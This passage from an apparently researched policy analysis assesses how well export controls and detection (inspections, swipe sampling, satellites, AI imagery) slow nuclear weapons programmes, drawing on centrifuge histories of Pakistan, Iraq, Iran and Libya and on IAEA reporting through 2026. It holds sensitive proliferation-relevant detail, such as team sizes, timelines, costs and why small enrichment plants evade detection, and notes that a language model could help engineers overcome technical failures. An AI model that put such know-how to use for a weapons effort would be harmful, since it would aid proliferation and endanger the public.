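These results don't transfer directly to AI, because recipients of sensitive help often got equipment, designs and experienced people together, so the data can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of hardware. Fuhrmann's finding about training scientists is the closest evidence on knowledge alone, but governments may seek training because they already plan to build a weapon. More generally, Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, questions the assumption in most studies that the causes of proliferation were the same in 2010 as in 1945, since nuclear technology has become easier to get and the non-proliferation regime has grown. Kaplow tests this assumption by fitting models to a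 moving window of years, which is better than pooling the whole nuclear age but leaves even fewer cases in each window.

None of these studies compares the effects of restriction and detection on proliferation in a single statistical model. Kroenig comes close in a footnote that adds NPT membership to the model. Members were less likely to acquire weapons, and the result for sensitive help did not change. But membership is a poor measure of detection, since inspectors in many member states mostly check declared sites. Miller has data on supply, intelligence errors and sanctions, but does not estimate how much each changed a country's chance of getting a weapon. A direct comparison would need records of refused exports and of the intelligence effort aimed at each country, and governments keep most of both secret.

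## Case histories: what export controls did to centrifuge and other weapons programmes

Histories of individual weapons programmes sometimes show what happens when a supplier refuses a sale, which statistics on nuclear assistance don't. The most informative ones concern the gas centrifuge, a tube that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya all worked on centrifuges while other governments tried, with varying effort, to keep them from getting what they needed. Some analysts conclude that export controls can no longer stop a country from building centrifuges, while others reply that controls still delay it.

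### A control system with a fourteen-year gap

For much of this history, the controls were far weaker than they are now. India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974, and by the end of July US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and his planning staff were discussing a meeting of supplier governments. Seven governments started the talks that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In early 1978, fifteen governments published common guidelines through the IAEA. These required safeguards only on what a buyer imported.

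Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses British archives to argue that the group was unfinished at this stage. France, which had not joined the NPT, refused to make sales conditional on safeguards at *all* of a buyer's nuclear facilities. A country outside the treaty could therefore import a reactor under safeguards and run another plant without inspection. Members also did not agree on dual-use goods, which officials called "grey areas", or on a routine way to share warnings about suspicious orders. The Carter administration then concentrated on discouraging reprocessing and moved the discussion to a separate international study. The full group met in September 1977 and did not meet again until March 1991.

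The discovery of Iraq's secret programme gave governments a reason to restart talks, and France was by then ready to join the NPT. A working group drafted dual-use rules in four meetings over nine months. In 1992 the members adopted them, made safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities a condition of significant new exports, and agreed to tell each other when they refused an export.

In *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI, 2007), Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko find that military use of goods bought for peaceful purposes played a prominent role in the known cases of proliferation, and they judge that all of these cases "represent export control failures". But some of what Pakistan bought in the 1970s needed no licence, so the sellers broke no rule. Such purchases are better evidence of what happens without dual-use controls than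 of how well the present controls work.

The long gap is also evidence that restrictions can be slow to agree. Suppliers had raised the dual-use problem by the mid-1970s, but it took a war with Iraq and a change in French policy for them to agree on a systematic response.

### Kemp's twenty centrifuge programmes

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that even the present controls miss the main problem. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the US State Department, contends that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controllable materials. The article draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. (In MIT News' *3 Questions*, an interview about the work, Kemp counts 21 programmes.)

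According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's edited volume *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), seventeen of the twenty countries began with small, simple machines that export restrictions do not effectively control. Fourteen reached, without foreign assistance, a level suitable for making weapons. Jenkins's review of the article puts the number at thirteen, but Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a press report on the same article, also gives fourteen, so that is the better figure. The argument would be the same with thirteen.

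The resources involved were small:

| Programme | People | Time |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Britain, from 1960 | No more than 15 technical staff | About 15 months to a design ready for mass production |
| Australia, from 1965 | Three at first, never more than six | Almost 6 years to a working cascade (a linked set of centrifuges) |
| Average of unaided programmes with known dates | | 25 months to a design ready for mass production, give or take 11 |

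Kemp estimates that about half a dozen trained engineers and a somewhat larger group of workers could make the centrifuges for a plant able to supply one weapon a year, and that the work would take them about a year. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the cost estimate from Kemp's article, as little as $20 million in 2014. Even if export controls raised that cost tenfold, most governments could still afford the plant.

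The basic centrifuge design spread largely because the United States published it. German and Austrian prisoners helped the Soviet Union perfect the machine by 1953. After their release, one of them, Gernot Zippe, rebuilt it for the US Atomic Energy Commission, and the US government published his reports between 1958 and 1960. It then tried to make centrifuge research secret throughout the West. New programmes still appeared in Israel, France, China, Australia, Sweden, Italy, India, Japan and Brazil, and almost all of them started from the published reports.

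Restrictions on plutonium also made centrifuges more attractive. Supplier countries tried to keep plutonium scarce by promoting reactors that are poor at producing the weapons-grade kind. Those reactors need enriched uranium, which at first only the major nuclear powers could sell. When the United States briefly stopped taking orders in 1973, its customers had another reason to want their own enrichment plants.

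Kemp concludes that governments should work mainly on the reasons states want nuclear weapons, but does not propose abolishing controls. According to Nextgov, Kemp thinks they still limit the spread of better centrifuges and of other routes to a bomb. Jenkins reports that Kemp also concedes in the article that controls make the work harder, because a state has to develop the technology itself and solve the problems that come up.

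### How far the twenty cases go

The chapter describes the twenty as countries that acquired centrifuges, so the list would leave out a government that tried and gave up early, or that considered trying and judged it too hard. Kemp rightly warns against drawing lessons only from the latest proliferators, because a sample chosen for its outcome can mislead about causes, but a list of successes has a similar weakness.

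Several of the programmes also belonged to rich industrial countries that nobody was trying to embargo. Sweden's success in the 1970s doesn't show that a poor country under sanctions could have done the same. Kemp answers that tools which were advanced in 1960 are now ordinary, and that published research, desktop computers and the internet make the work easier still. That is convincing for equipment and information but less so for management, and Kemp accepts that a state must still know how to run a research programme.

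Even countries with good engineers keep buying abroad. The Belfer Center notes that China, India and Pakistan still obtain weapons-related goods through black and grey markets. They would have little reason to do so if they could make everything as well and as cheaply at home. Controls on these goods presumably still burden their programmes but have not stopped them.

Carnegie (2010), introducing a discussion with Kroenig and the nuclear analyst David Albright, said that states pursuing nuclear weapons rarely generate programmes on their own, which is nearly the opposite of Kemp's view. The disagreement is partly about which countries to count. Kemp includes countries such as Italy and Sweden, which built centrifuges but never made a weapon. Most of the recent centrifuge programmes with military aims did get help from abroad. Kemp argues that many of them could have managed without it, but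 that is much harder to check than how many got help, because it is a claim about what would have happened.

### What the Atomic Energy Commission expected

American officials had asked the same question half a century earlier. In February 1960 Union Carbide, an AEC contractor, estimated how long different kinds of countries, using centrifuges, would need to make highly enriched uranium for weapons, and it revised the estimates in 1964. Both sets appear in the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

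| Type of country | Examples given in 1960 | 1960 estimate | 1964, without US know-how | 1964, with US know-how |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | West Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | 9 years | 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with help from an industrial country | Not possible | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

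The 1964 figures imply that withholding American know-how would delay an industrial country by three years and an intermediate country by two, and that withholding advisers and equipment would stop a non-industrial country altogether. These are a contractor's guesses, but they are among the few estimates of how many years denial adds to a weapons programme. Kemp's argument, put in these terms, is that hardly any countries still belong to the non-industrial group.

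The AEC estimates are much longer than Kemp's average of 25 months, but they cover more of the work. Kemp's figure stops when a design is ready for mass production. Adding a year to make the machines brings it to about three years, not counting the time to install them and get the plant running. Union Carbide's small team had built and operated a cascade within about 15 months, yet the company lengthened its estimates in 1964, perhaps because it had learned how much more work it takes to get from a working machine to a working plant.

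The AEC wanted allies to keep their research secret too. The National Security Archive reports that a secrecy understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands has been in effect since 1960. It didn't prevent the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan from stealing Dutch-held designs in the 1970s, and couldn't withdraw what the United States had already published. AEC staff had recognised that classification would protect only the latest advances, so they also recommended controls on the uranium trade. The history of centrifuges partly supports that advice, since a country that can make its own machines still needs uranium.

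### Four programmes under restriction

If controls buy time, programmes that faced them should have taken longer. The four best-known cases give a very wide range.

| Programme | Starting point | Later milestone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Stolen designs, 1974 | Working centrifuges by 1978 | About 4 years |
| Iraq | Start of centrifuge work, summer 1987 | A modified European design under test by January 1991 | About 3.5 years |
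| Iran | First designs and parts, 1987 | First full cascade under test, April 2006 | About 19 years |
| Libya | Start of the secret programme | Other governments find out; no weapon | About 16 years |

The times are only roughly comparable because the milestones differ. Pakistan and Iraq did the work in the table before the NSG had dual-use rules, while Iran and Libya did much of theirs afterwards, so the times are consistent with tighter controls causing delay. But the four countries also differed in their engineers, managers, designs and desire for a weapon, and the details of each case make that explanation less convincing.

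**Pakistan.** The largest item that suppliers denied Pakistan was a French reprocessing plant, which would have given it a plutonium route to a bomb. When France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it would cancel the sale, A.Q. Khan had already supplied centrifuge designs from Urenco, the British-Dutch-German enrichment company, and returned home to run the enrichment effort. The cancellation left Pakistan with one promising route instead of the two it had wanted, but it didn't cause the enrichment effort, which was already under way.

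Pakistan's buyers then avoided controlled nuclear equipment and ordered dual-use goods from firms in Urenco's supply chain. Stewart traces the case of inverters, electrical devices common in industry, some versions of which suit centrifuges. Britain had signs as early as 1976 that Pakistan might want them. Officials did not settle on export licensing for inverters until October 1978, and Pakistan had working centrifuges that same year. A senior trade official agreed to licensing reluctantly, doubting that it would work and worrying that it would harm ordinary exports. The NSG was not meeting, so Britain had to approach other countries one by one, including five that it believed made inverters and six more that might be able to.

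Washington meanwhile ran a diplomatic campaign that concentrated on reprocessing rather than enrichment. The National Security Archive calls the allied effort half-hearted, because Cold War priorities came first. Britain was anxious not to drive Pakistan closer to the Soviet Union.

Kemp accepts that attempts to block purchases delayed Pakistan, but neither Kemp nor Stewart estimates by how much. Kemp puts more weight on Pakistan's own mistake of relying on Khan's stolen drawings, which lacked key specifications and were for an advanced machine that was hard to make. After many compromises, Pakistan ended up with a centrifuge that performed worse than those of most independent programmes. Kemp thinks Pakistan would probably have gone faster without the stolen design. Kroenig's account of Chinese technicians staying until the enrichment plant worked is a reason to doubt that Pakistan could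 have done everything alone, though it doesn't contradict Kemp's point about the drawings.

**Iraq before 1991.** An Israeli air strike destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Kemp thinks the attack strengthened Iraq's nuclear ambitions and turned it towards building its own centrifuges. According to exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, the centrifuge programme began in 1987 with an old and inefficient American design, and by early 1988 it was having trouble making components and running test machines. Iraq also worked on electromagnetic separation, a slow method that the United States had used in the 1940s and later made public, so Iraq depended less on the goods that suppliers were watching.

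Expert help rescued Iraq's centrifuge programme. A German firm became one of its most important contacts, and Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) report in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* that several disaffected German engineers enabled Iraq to build a modified version of an old Urenco machine. Iraq was testing it in the days before the war of January 1991. Even so, the programme took about 42 months to get that far, while the unaided programmes Kemp studied took an average of 25 months to have a design ready for mass production.

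Export controls are hard to credit with that delay, because the dual-use rules did not yet exist. In the MIT News interview, Kemp suggests that Iraq's own political and bureaucratic institutions may have held it back. The German help is still good evidence for restricting expert assistance. The engineers gave practical guidance on work they had done themselves, and Iraq's progress before and after it suggests that governments would have gained a good deal by stopping them, which a list of controlled equipment would not have done.

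**Iran.** Iran took far longer to build a full centrifuge cascade than the help from its suppliers would suggest. It received its first blueprints and components in 1987, but Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1* reports that the early designs were incomplete and that Khan sent fuller ones only in the mid-1990s. Iran has acknowledged running a limited number of tests with uranium gas in 1999 and 2002. It suspended enrichment in November 2003 during negotiations with other governments and resumed it in January 2006, three months before it began testing its first full cascade.

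The suspension accounts for about two of the 19 years. As far as anyone knows, sabotage accounts for little of the rest, since the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iranian centrifuges only after the first cascade was running. Most of the delay seems to come from poor designs, slow development and difficulty getting parts, but the sources don't show how much each contributed.

Kemp uses Khan's unreliable help as evidence that black markets matter less than people think. But the bad designs can also be seen as partly a result of restriction. Iran had to buy from Khan because legitimate sellers would not supply it, while a customer who could order openly from Urenco would have received complete drawings, training and replacement parts. Kemp argues, however, that Iran's earlier programme, or a simple machine of its own, might have served it better. If so, Iran lost time by choosing to buy, and export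 controls were not the only reason for that choice.

Libya had a centrifuge programme before it dealt with Khan, but came to rely on him for designs and parts. It never made a nuclear weapon. Kemp regards Libya as the clearest case of a state held back by its own institutions, and adds that barriers to technology can make such weaknesses worse. A badly run programme may stop when it cannot buy a part that a well-run programme could often make itself. If that is right, controls delay the countries least able to build a bomb more than they delay the countries that should worry other governments most.

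A language model that helped engineers work out why a machine kept failing could remove some of the difficulty that defeated Libya. It would probably add less to a programme like Sweden's, and help less with officials who hid bad news or appointed the wrong people.

### When delay is useful

In 1994, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment made the moderate case for export controls, arguing that they cannot block a determined state but can buy time. The four histories are consistent with this, but they give much stronger evidence that controls cannot block a determined state than that they delay one by any particular amount of time.

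These cases also suggest that delaying a programme achieves little unless somebody uses the time to stop it. Libya's programme was still struggling when Britain and the United States persuaded Muammar Gaddafi to give it up in return for sanctions relief and better relations. Iraq had reached the testing stage when it went to war with a coalition that then forced inspections on it. In both countries, a faster programme might have produced a weapon first. Opponents of Pakistan's programme had some time too, but after the reprocessing plant was cancelled they were not willing to risk the Cold War alliance with Pakistan to stop enrichment.

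A different kind of control may have worked better on reactors. In 2007 Israel bombed a Syrian reactor that North Korea had apparently helped to build, and the programme did not recover. Kemp attributes this to Syria's inability to rebuild the reactor alone. Iraq, by contrast, had responded to a similar attack by developing centrifuges. When a country depends on a foreign supplier for something large and hard to replace, a single loss of that item can end the effort, as Jin and colleagues' inspection game would predict.

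### Fewer sellers and more self-sufficient buyers

Missile programmes may advance even when controls reduce trade. Pollack's (2011) review of policies against the spread of missiles found that the two most effective had been export-control diplomacy, which reduced supply, and pressure on importers, which reduced demand. Yet Iran, Syria and North Korea were deploying more missiles and moving to better types. Salisbury likewise notes that North Korea has made large advances in ballistic missiles despite an embargo on the technology.

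These findings are consistent if controls discourage casual buyers while the most committed ones learn to make what they need, and some of those then become sellers. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, concluded that traditional controls leave such trade largely unaffected, though in some cases they slow weapons development or raise its political and financial cost. MIT News reports that Kemp found evidence in public sources that North Korea had learned to build centrifuges and other enrichment equipment itself, which would let it avoid restrictions on buying them.

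Home production can make a weapons programme harder to detect. Pakistan, Iran, Libya and others began centrifuge work before they turned to foreign sellers, and their purchases gave outsiders much of their chance to notice. Kemp warns that if governments close down the black market, future programmes may stay entirely domestic, remain secret for longer and be more likely to succeed. The "catch-all" rules cannot make up for this on their own, because officials can block the export of an ordinary industrial part only if they have some reason to suspect the buyer.

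In the Allison–Herzog model, a control that slowed P a little could therefore also lower D. The history also suggests that controlling basic centrifuges is a poor way to lower the ceiling on P, since so many countries have built them. Uranium supply, advanced centrifuges and reactors are better candidates for control, because substitutes for them are harder to make.

### The states that never tried

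These cases are limited as evidence because in all of them the government went ahead. If controls convinced another government that a weapon would take too long or cost too much, that government would not appear in any history of procurement. Researchers who study only the countries that tried will therefore tend to find that controls fail.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that economic and political sanctions are a successful tool against proliferation, but that selection effects have largely hidden their success. A country with much to lose from sanctions is less likely to start a programme at all, so sanctions usually fall on countries that have already decided to bear them. The same reasoning applies less directly to export controls, because the threat of sanctions is meant to influence a government's decision, while a refused licence mostly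 affects what its engineers can do afterwards.

Counting the states that controls deter could considerably change the comparison with detection. In the fast case of the Allison–Herzog model, with a constant attempt rate, a control that persuaded half the would-be proliferators not to start would cut R(10) from 0.40 to 0.20, a far larger reduction than the large detection programme achieves. Nobody knows whether real controls deter half of would-be proliferators, a tenth or almost none.

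High estimates of how many countries export controls kept from building centrifuges call for some caution. Kemp points out that most of the countries that did build them stopped short of a weapon. He suggests that they valued their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States, or felt bound by the norm against nuclear weapons. Technical difficulty can't explain their restraint, because they had already overcome the hardest part. Some of the countries that never built centrifuges probably held back for the same reasons, so crediting export controls with every one of them would overstate the effect of controls as badly as the procurement histories understate it.

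Better evidence would come from the internal papers of governments that considered a weapon and decided against it. These might show whether ministers worried about getting equipment, being caught or losing an ally. Stewart's use of newly opened British files shows how much such records can add on the suppliers' side. Researchers would need comparable files from would-be buyers to tell how often controls deterred them from ordering.

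## The record and cost of detection

Histories of export controls mostly cover countries that continued their programmes despite the controls, which makes controls look less effective than they are. Histories of detection can include only the programmes that somebody found, so they overstate how well detection works, and nobody knows by how much.

### Programmes found since 1991

Allison and Herzog count four clear secret efforts that came to light after 1991. The table gives approximate dates from the public record.

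| Programme | Secret work began | Discovery | Time unseen | Did discovery stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, electromagnetic separation | About 1982 | 1991, by inspectors after Iraq lost the Gulf War | About 9 years | Yes, under inspections that the war's victors imposed |
| Iran, enrichment and heavy water | By 1987 | 2002, by an exiled opposition group | About 15 years | No; enrichment paused for about two years |
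| Syria, reactor | About 2001 | 2007, by Israeli intelligence | About 6 years | Yes; Israel bombed the reactor that year |
| North Korea, enrichment | Late 1990s | 2002, by US intelligence | About 5 years | No; it tested a plutonium weapon in 2006 |

Allison and Herzog describe the North Korean case as a programme that restarted after a freeze from 1994 to 2002. But North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its plutonium reactor openly, so the table covers its uranium enrichment, which it hid.

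Routine inspections uncovered none of these programmes. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, credits the IAEA itself with detecting violations in only one of the cases under review, North Korea, where samples indicated in 1992 that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. Inspections also help indirectly. Because inspectors watch the declared plants, a government that wants a weapon may have to build secret ones, which costs more and takes longer.

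The four programmes went unseen for about nine years on average. If a secret programme had the same chance of discovery every year, that average would imply only a 28 per cent chance of finding it within three years, roughly the time a capable country might need to design and make centrifuges for a small plant. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require cutting the average time to discovery to about 16 months. Real programmes get easier to spot as they grow, so the chance in the first few years is probably even lower than 28 per cent. The average also leaves out any programme that is still hidden.

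The record is hard to reconcile with the Allison–Herzog model, in which a programme that starts today has almost no chance of escaping detection. The model covers whether detectors find a programme but not when, so it would fit the record if they found nearly every programme eventually. But a government gains much less from learning about a weapon after it exists.

The same four cases also support the model's attempt rate of 0.05 a year. Allison and Herzog calculate a rate of about 0.11 from four discoveries in 34 years, then lower it to 0.06 by leaving out Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes began before 1991. But Iran received its first centrifuge designs in 1987, so the same rule would exclude it too, leaving only Syria and a rate of 0.03. Counting all four and adding Libya, which they omit, would give 0.15. The model's risk figures are proportional to this rate, so the totals could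 be between about half and three times the published ones, depending on which cases are counted.

### Errors in intelligence estimates

Intelligence services both underestimate and overestimate weapons programmes. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper that seems to be an early version of Montgomery and Mount's study of US estimates, calls the American record uneven. In a rough count based on Miller's 60 declassified assessments, which cover countries with and without nuclear energy programmes, US analysts underestimated weapons programmes 35 per cent of the time, overestimated them 30 per cent of the time and were about right 35 per cent of the time.

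Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for general readers, likewise describes exaggerated alarms about proliferation and weapons programmes that came as a surprise. US predictions appear to have improved over time, and the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation* tests several explanations for the improvement.

Overestimates can do serious harm. In 2002 US intelligence wrongly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors returned to Iraq and found no evidence of this, but the United States invaded in March 2003. The Allison–Herzog model has no false alarms, so it leaves out both this harm and one of the main benefits of inspectors, their ability to show that a suspicion is wrong.

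### Material accounting and the 90 per cent goal

The oldest safeguards method is bookkeeping. An operator declares how much nuclear material a plant holds, and inspectors measure a sample of it to check. The IAEA's 2001 safeguards glossary, which Allison and Herzog cite for their 90 per cent figure, defines detection probability as the chance of detecting a diversion of nuclear material if one has occurred. For accounting checks, it lists 90 per cent as the "high" level and 20 per cent as the "low" one. Inspectors choose a level in advance and use it to decide how many items to measure:

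n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items in a store, D is the number that a diverter would have to empty, and β is the accepted chance of missing the diversion. Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", about enough that someone might be able to make a bomb, so a diverter would have to empty four cans. Inspectors have to measure 88 cans for a 90 per cent chance of detection, 32 for a 50 per cent chance and 11 for a 20 per cent chance.

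The IAEA's 2022 glossary warns that the actual chance of detection may be lower than the chosen level, because a measurement can miss an emptied item. If the instrument detects only four in five emptied cans, measuring 88 cans gives about an 82 per cent chance of detection.

Plants that handle material in bulk are harder to check. In a reprocessing plant, plutonium flows through pipes as a liquid, and inspectors compare what went in with what came out and what is left. Because of measurement errors, the accounts rarely balance exactly, and a diverter can try to hide a theft within the usual discrepancy. According to Nuclear Engineering International, instruments that measure an item without taking a sample typically have an uncertainty of 1 to 10 per cent, compared with 0.1 to 1 per cent for laboratory analysis.

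Even a 0.1 per cent error matters in a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the error on its annual balance is 0.1 per cent, the error is 8 kg, or one significant quantity. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, inspectors would have only about a 9 per cent chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg. To reach 90 per cent, they would have to cut the error to about 2.2 kg. The IAEA also uses cameras and seals and can check the accounts more often, so its overall chance of detection should be higher.

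The 90 per cent goal doesn't apply to undeclared sites, because inspectors have no list of items to sample there. Even for declared material, an advisory group proposed the detection goals in 1977 as provisional planning guidelines, not as requirements, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*.

Allison and Herzog nevertheless take the figure to imply that safeguards miss about 10 per cent of undeclared enrichment. If the chance of finding a secret plant today were 90 per cent, detectors would be about five points ahead under their equations instead of 30. Starting the slow case from that gap, with the same growth and upgrades, raises R(10) from 0.17 to about 0.39. The large detection programme then lowers it to about 0.21, a cut of roughly half instead of 98 per cent. This result is therefore sensitive to the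 starting gap, although an endnote describes the simulations as robust to it as long as detectors are ahead.

### Swipe samples, satellites and wider access

Environmental sampling can reveal work that the accounts leave out. Enrichment plants shed uranium particles that are very hard to clean up completely, so inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth and laboratories measure how enriched the individual particles are. In January 2023, swipes at Iran's Fordow plant picked up particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, although Iran had declared enrichment only up to 60 per cent.

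A swipe sample doesn't show where the uranium it picks up was enriched. In 2003 inspectors found highly enriched particles in Iran, and they took about two years to establish that most had probably arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan. The method also depends on getting an inspector into or near the right building.

Satellites can cover a whole country without its permission. They show new construction, traffic and the heat from a reactor well, but are poor at showing what goes on under a roof or in a tunnel. US intelligence had satellite images of the Syrian reactor building before 2007, but Syria had disguised its shape. Photographs taken on the ground and inside the building made the identification much firmer.

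The Additional Protocol gives inspectors some access beyond declared sites. A state that accepts it has to report more of its nuclear activity, including uranium mining, fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of centrifuge components. Inspectors can ask to visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swipe samples there. They still need a reason to choose a location and can't search a country at will.

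Iran's case gives some idea of how much the protocol adds. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021, and inspectors have made none of these wider visits since. The IAEA said in its June 2026 report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, that it can give no credible assurance about undeclared material or activities there until Iran applies the protocol again. The agency also lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops in 2021 and cannot estimate how many centrifuges the country has.

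Iran also stopped following the current rule that a state must provide design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. The older version of the rule normally allowed a state to wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. A government could therefore finish most of an enrichment plant before telling inspectors, who would lose the years when construction is easiest to notice.

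The protocol is voluntary, so a government planning a secret programme can decline it or stop applying it. A refusal may make other governments suspicious, but they can't infer much from it alone, because some countries refuse to protect their sovereignty or commercial secrets.

### Why small centrifuge plants are hard to see

A centrifuge plant gives satellites very little to detect. By a rough calculation, a plant that could enrich enough natural uranium for one weapon a year would fit inside an ordinary warehouse and use about 100 kilowatts of electricity, less than many large supermarkets use. A reactor that makes enough plutonium for one weapon a year produces around 25 megawatts of heat, about 250 times as much power, which it must get rid of.

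Centrifuges also release little uranium. The gas inside them is below atmospheric pressure, so a small leak lets air in more readily than uranium out. Particles escape during maintenance and when workers connect or disconnect containers, but they are hard to find away from the building.

A plant can be much smaller still if it starts with already enriched uranium. Going from natural uranium to 60 per cent takes about 99 per cent of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 per cent, the usual weapons grade. A government with a hidden stock of 60 per cent material would therefore need only a tiny plant to enrich it to weapons grade. Tracking such stocks is especially important for this reason, but inspectors can no longer do so in Iran.

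### Inspections in Iran since June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites between 13 and 24 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw its inspectors. In July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new procedures in September, but Iran declared that agreement terminated in November.

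Access had partly recovered by early 2026. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), by 27 February inspectors had visited 12 of the 13 declared facilities that the June attacks had not affected. The exception was a power station in early construction, which held no nuclear material. Inspectors had not visited any of the bombed sites.

The United States and Israel attacked again the next day, and inspections stopped once more. The only later visits the IAEA has reported were to the Bushehr power station. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that the latest took place from 12 to 15 September. In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the US president was threatening further attacks. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*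 (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting that month.

The main worry is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the IAEA's director general has said could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors had verified almost all of it before the attacks. The IAEA aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but by November 2026 it had not been able to check this stock for about 17 months. It doesn't know how much is left or where it is.

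The IAEA also still can't tell exactly where Iran's newest enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran declared the plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the attacks targeted.

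Satellite images have only partly made up for the missing inspections. The IAEA used them to identify damaged buildings and regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored enriched uranium. It also saw activity at the bombed enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow but couldn't establish its purpose. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* names the Pickaxe Mountain tunnel complex as a place where Iran could rebuild its centrifuge programme, but images of tunnel entrances can't show whether it is doing so.

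Better sensors would not have prevented most of this loss, since the IAEA already had methods for verifying the stock and lacked only access. The attacks badly damaged Iran's known plants but made it much harder to find out what remained. Rauf's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (2025) similarly describes the strikes as a major blow to both the nuclear programme and the system for verifying it. In the Allison–Herzog model, detection can only stay level or improve, but in Iran it has worsened sharply.

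### What AI has done for detection so far

AI is well suited to the repetitive part of image analysis. In a 2017 experiment, researchers at the University of Missouri used a neural network to look for missile sites across about 90,000 square kilometres of China. People using the network finished the search in about 42 minutes, when it would otherwise have taken about 60 hours. Accuracy was about 90 per cent either way. Current models would presumably do better.

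Missile sites are fairly easy to detect because they are outdoors and have a distinctive layout, whereas a centrifuge plant can look like any other industrial building. Allison and Herzog report that combining thermal images with AI has shown early promise for finding nuclear activity, but deliberate concealment still makes automatic detection difficult. No published test appears to have measured how often AI finds a hidden enrichment plant. Such a test would be hard to run because researchers know of very few secret plants on which to train or test a system.

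False alarms also create more work for inspectors than for image analysts. Suppose a country has 200,000 buildings that could hold a small plant, and software wrongly flags 1 per cent of them. Inspectors would have 2,000 buildings to investigate in that country alone. The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications worldwide in 2025. AI could narrow the list by combining images with other evidence, but inspectors may still have to enter the buildings that remain.

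For now, AI probably helps most where the IAEA already has data, such as camera footage from declared plants. Reviewing that footage faster would free inspectors for other work. AI would help less with finding a plant without cameras, which is the task that matters most in the model.

### What the budgets cover

The figures below are approximate. The two US figures are what Congress provided for fiscal year 2024.

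| Budget | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards, regular budget | About €150 million a year | Inspections, laboratories and analysis worldwide |
| US National Nuclear Security Administration, non-proliferation research | About $728 million | Finding secret programmes and nuclear explosions, and related research |
| US Commerce Department, Bureau of Industry and Security | About $191 million | Licensing and enforcement for dual-use exports of every kind |

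The United States alone spends several times as much on this research as the IAEA spends on safeguards worldwide. The IAEA has complained that its funding has not kept pace with demand, but more money would not solve its most urgent problem, which is getting inspectors into Isfahan.

Dividing each budget by the risk it removes wouldn't show which strategy gives better value, because the budgets don't match the two strategies. The Bureau of Industry and Security also controls advanced chips and exports to Russia, so only part of its money goes on nuclear goods. The IAEA mostly confirms that countries with peaceful nuclear programs are keeping them peaceful, which those countries value because it makes nuclear trade easier. American spy satellites and informants are funded from an intelligence budget of more than $70 billion, and the public can't see how much of that concerns nuclear weapons.

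Exporters bear much of the cost of controls. If firms submit 40,000 licence applications a year and each costs $5,000 in staff time and delay, the total is $200 million, excluding lost sales, which is more than the bureau's budget. Detection also imposes costs on plant operators, who have to keep records and make time for inspectors, but these fall mainly on the nuclear industry, while dual-use controls affect many firms outside it.

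Some of the most useful detection may be cheap. An exile group exposed Iran's programme in 2002, and the Associated Press reports that the United States recently offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. The maximum reward is less than 3 per cent of the research budget in the table, and the government pays only if somebody comes forward. Officials can't count on a defector, though, and they have to check what a defector tells them.

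### Acting on a discovery

Detection also reduces risk only if someone acts on it. Findlay, in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, finds that none of the known violations, including those of Iraq, Iran, North Korea, Libya and Syria, was handled through the process set out in the IAEA's rules, and that governments improvised each time. The response to Iran has lasted more than two decades. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, describe one IAEA investigation from 2002 to 2015 and another that began in 2019.

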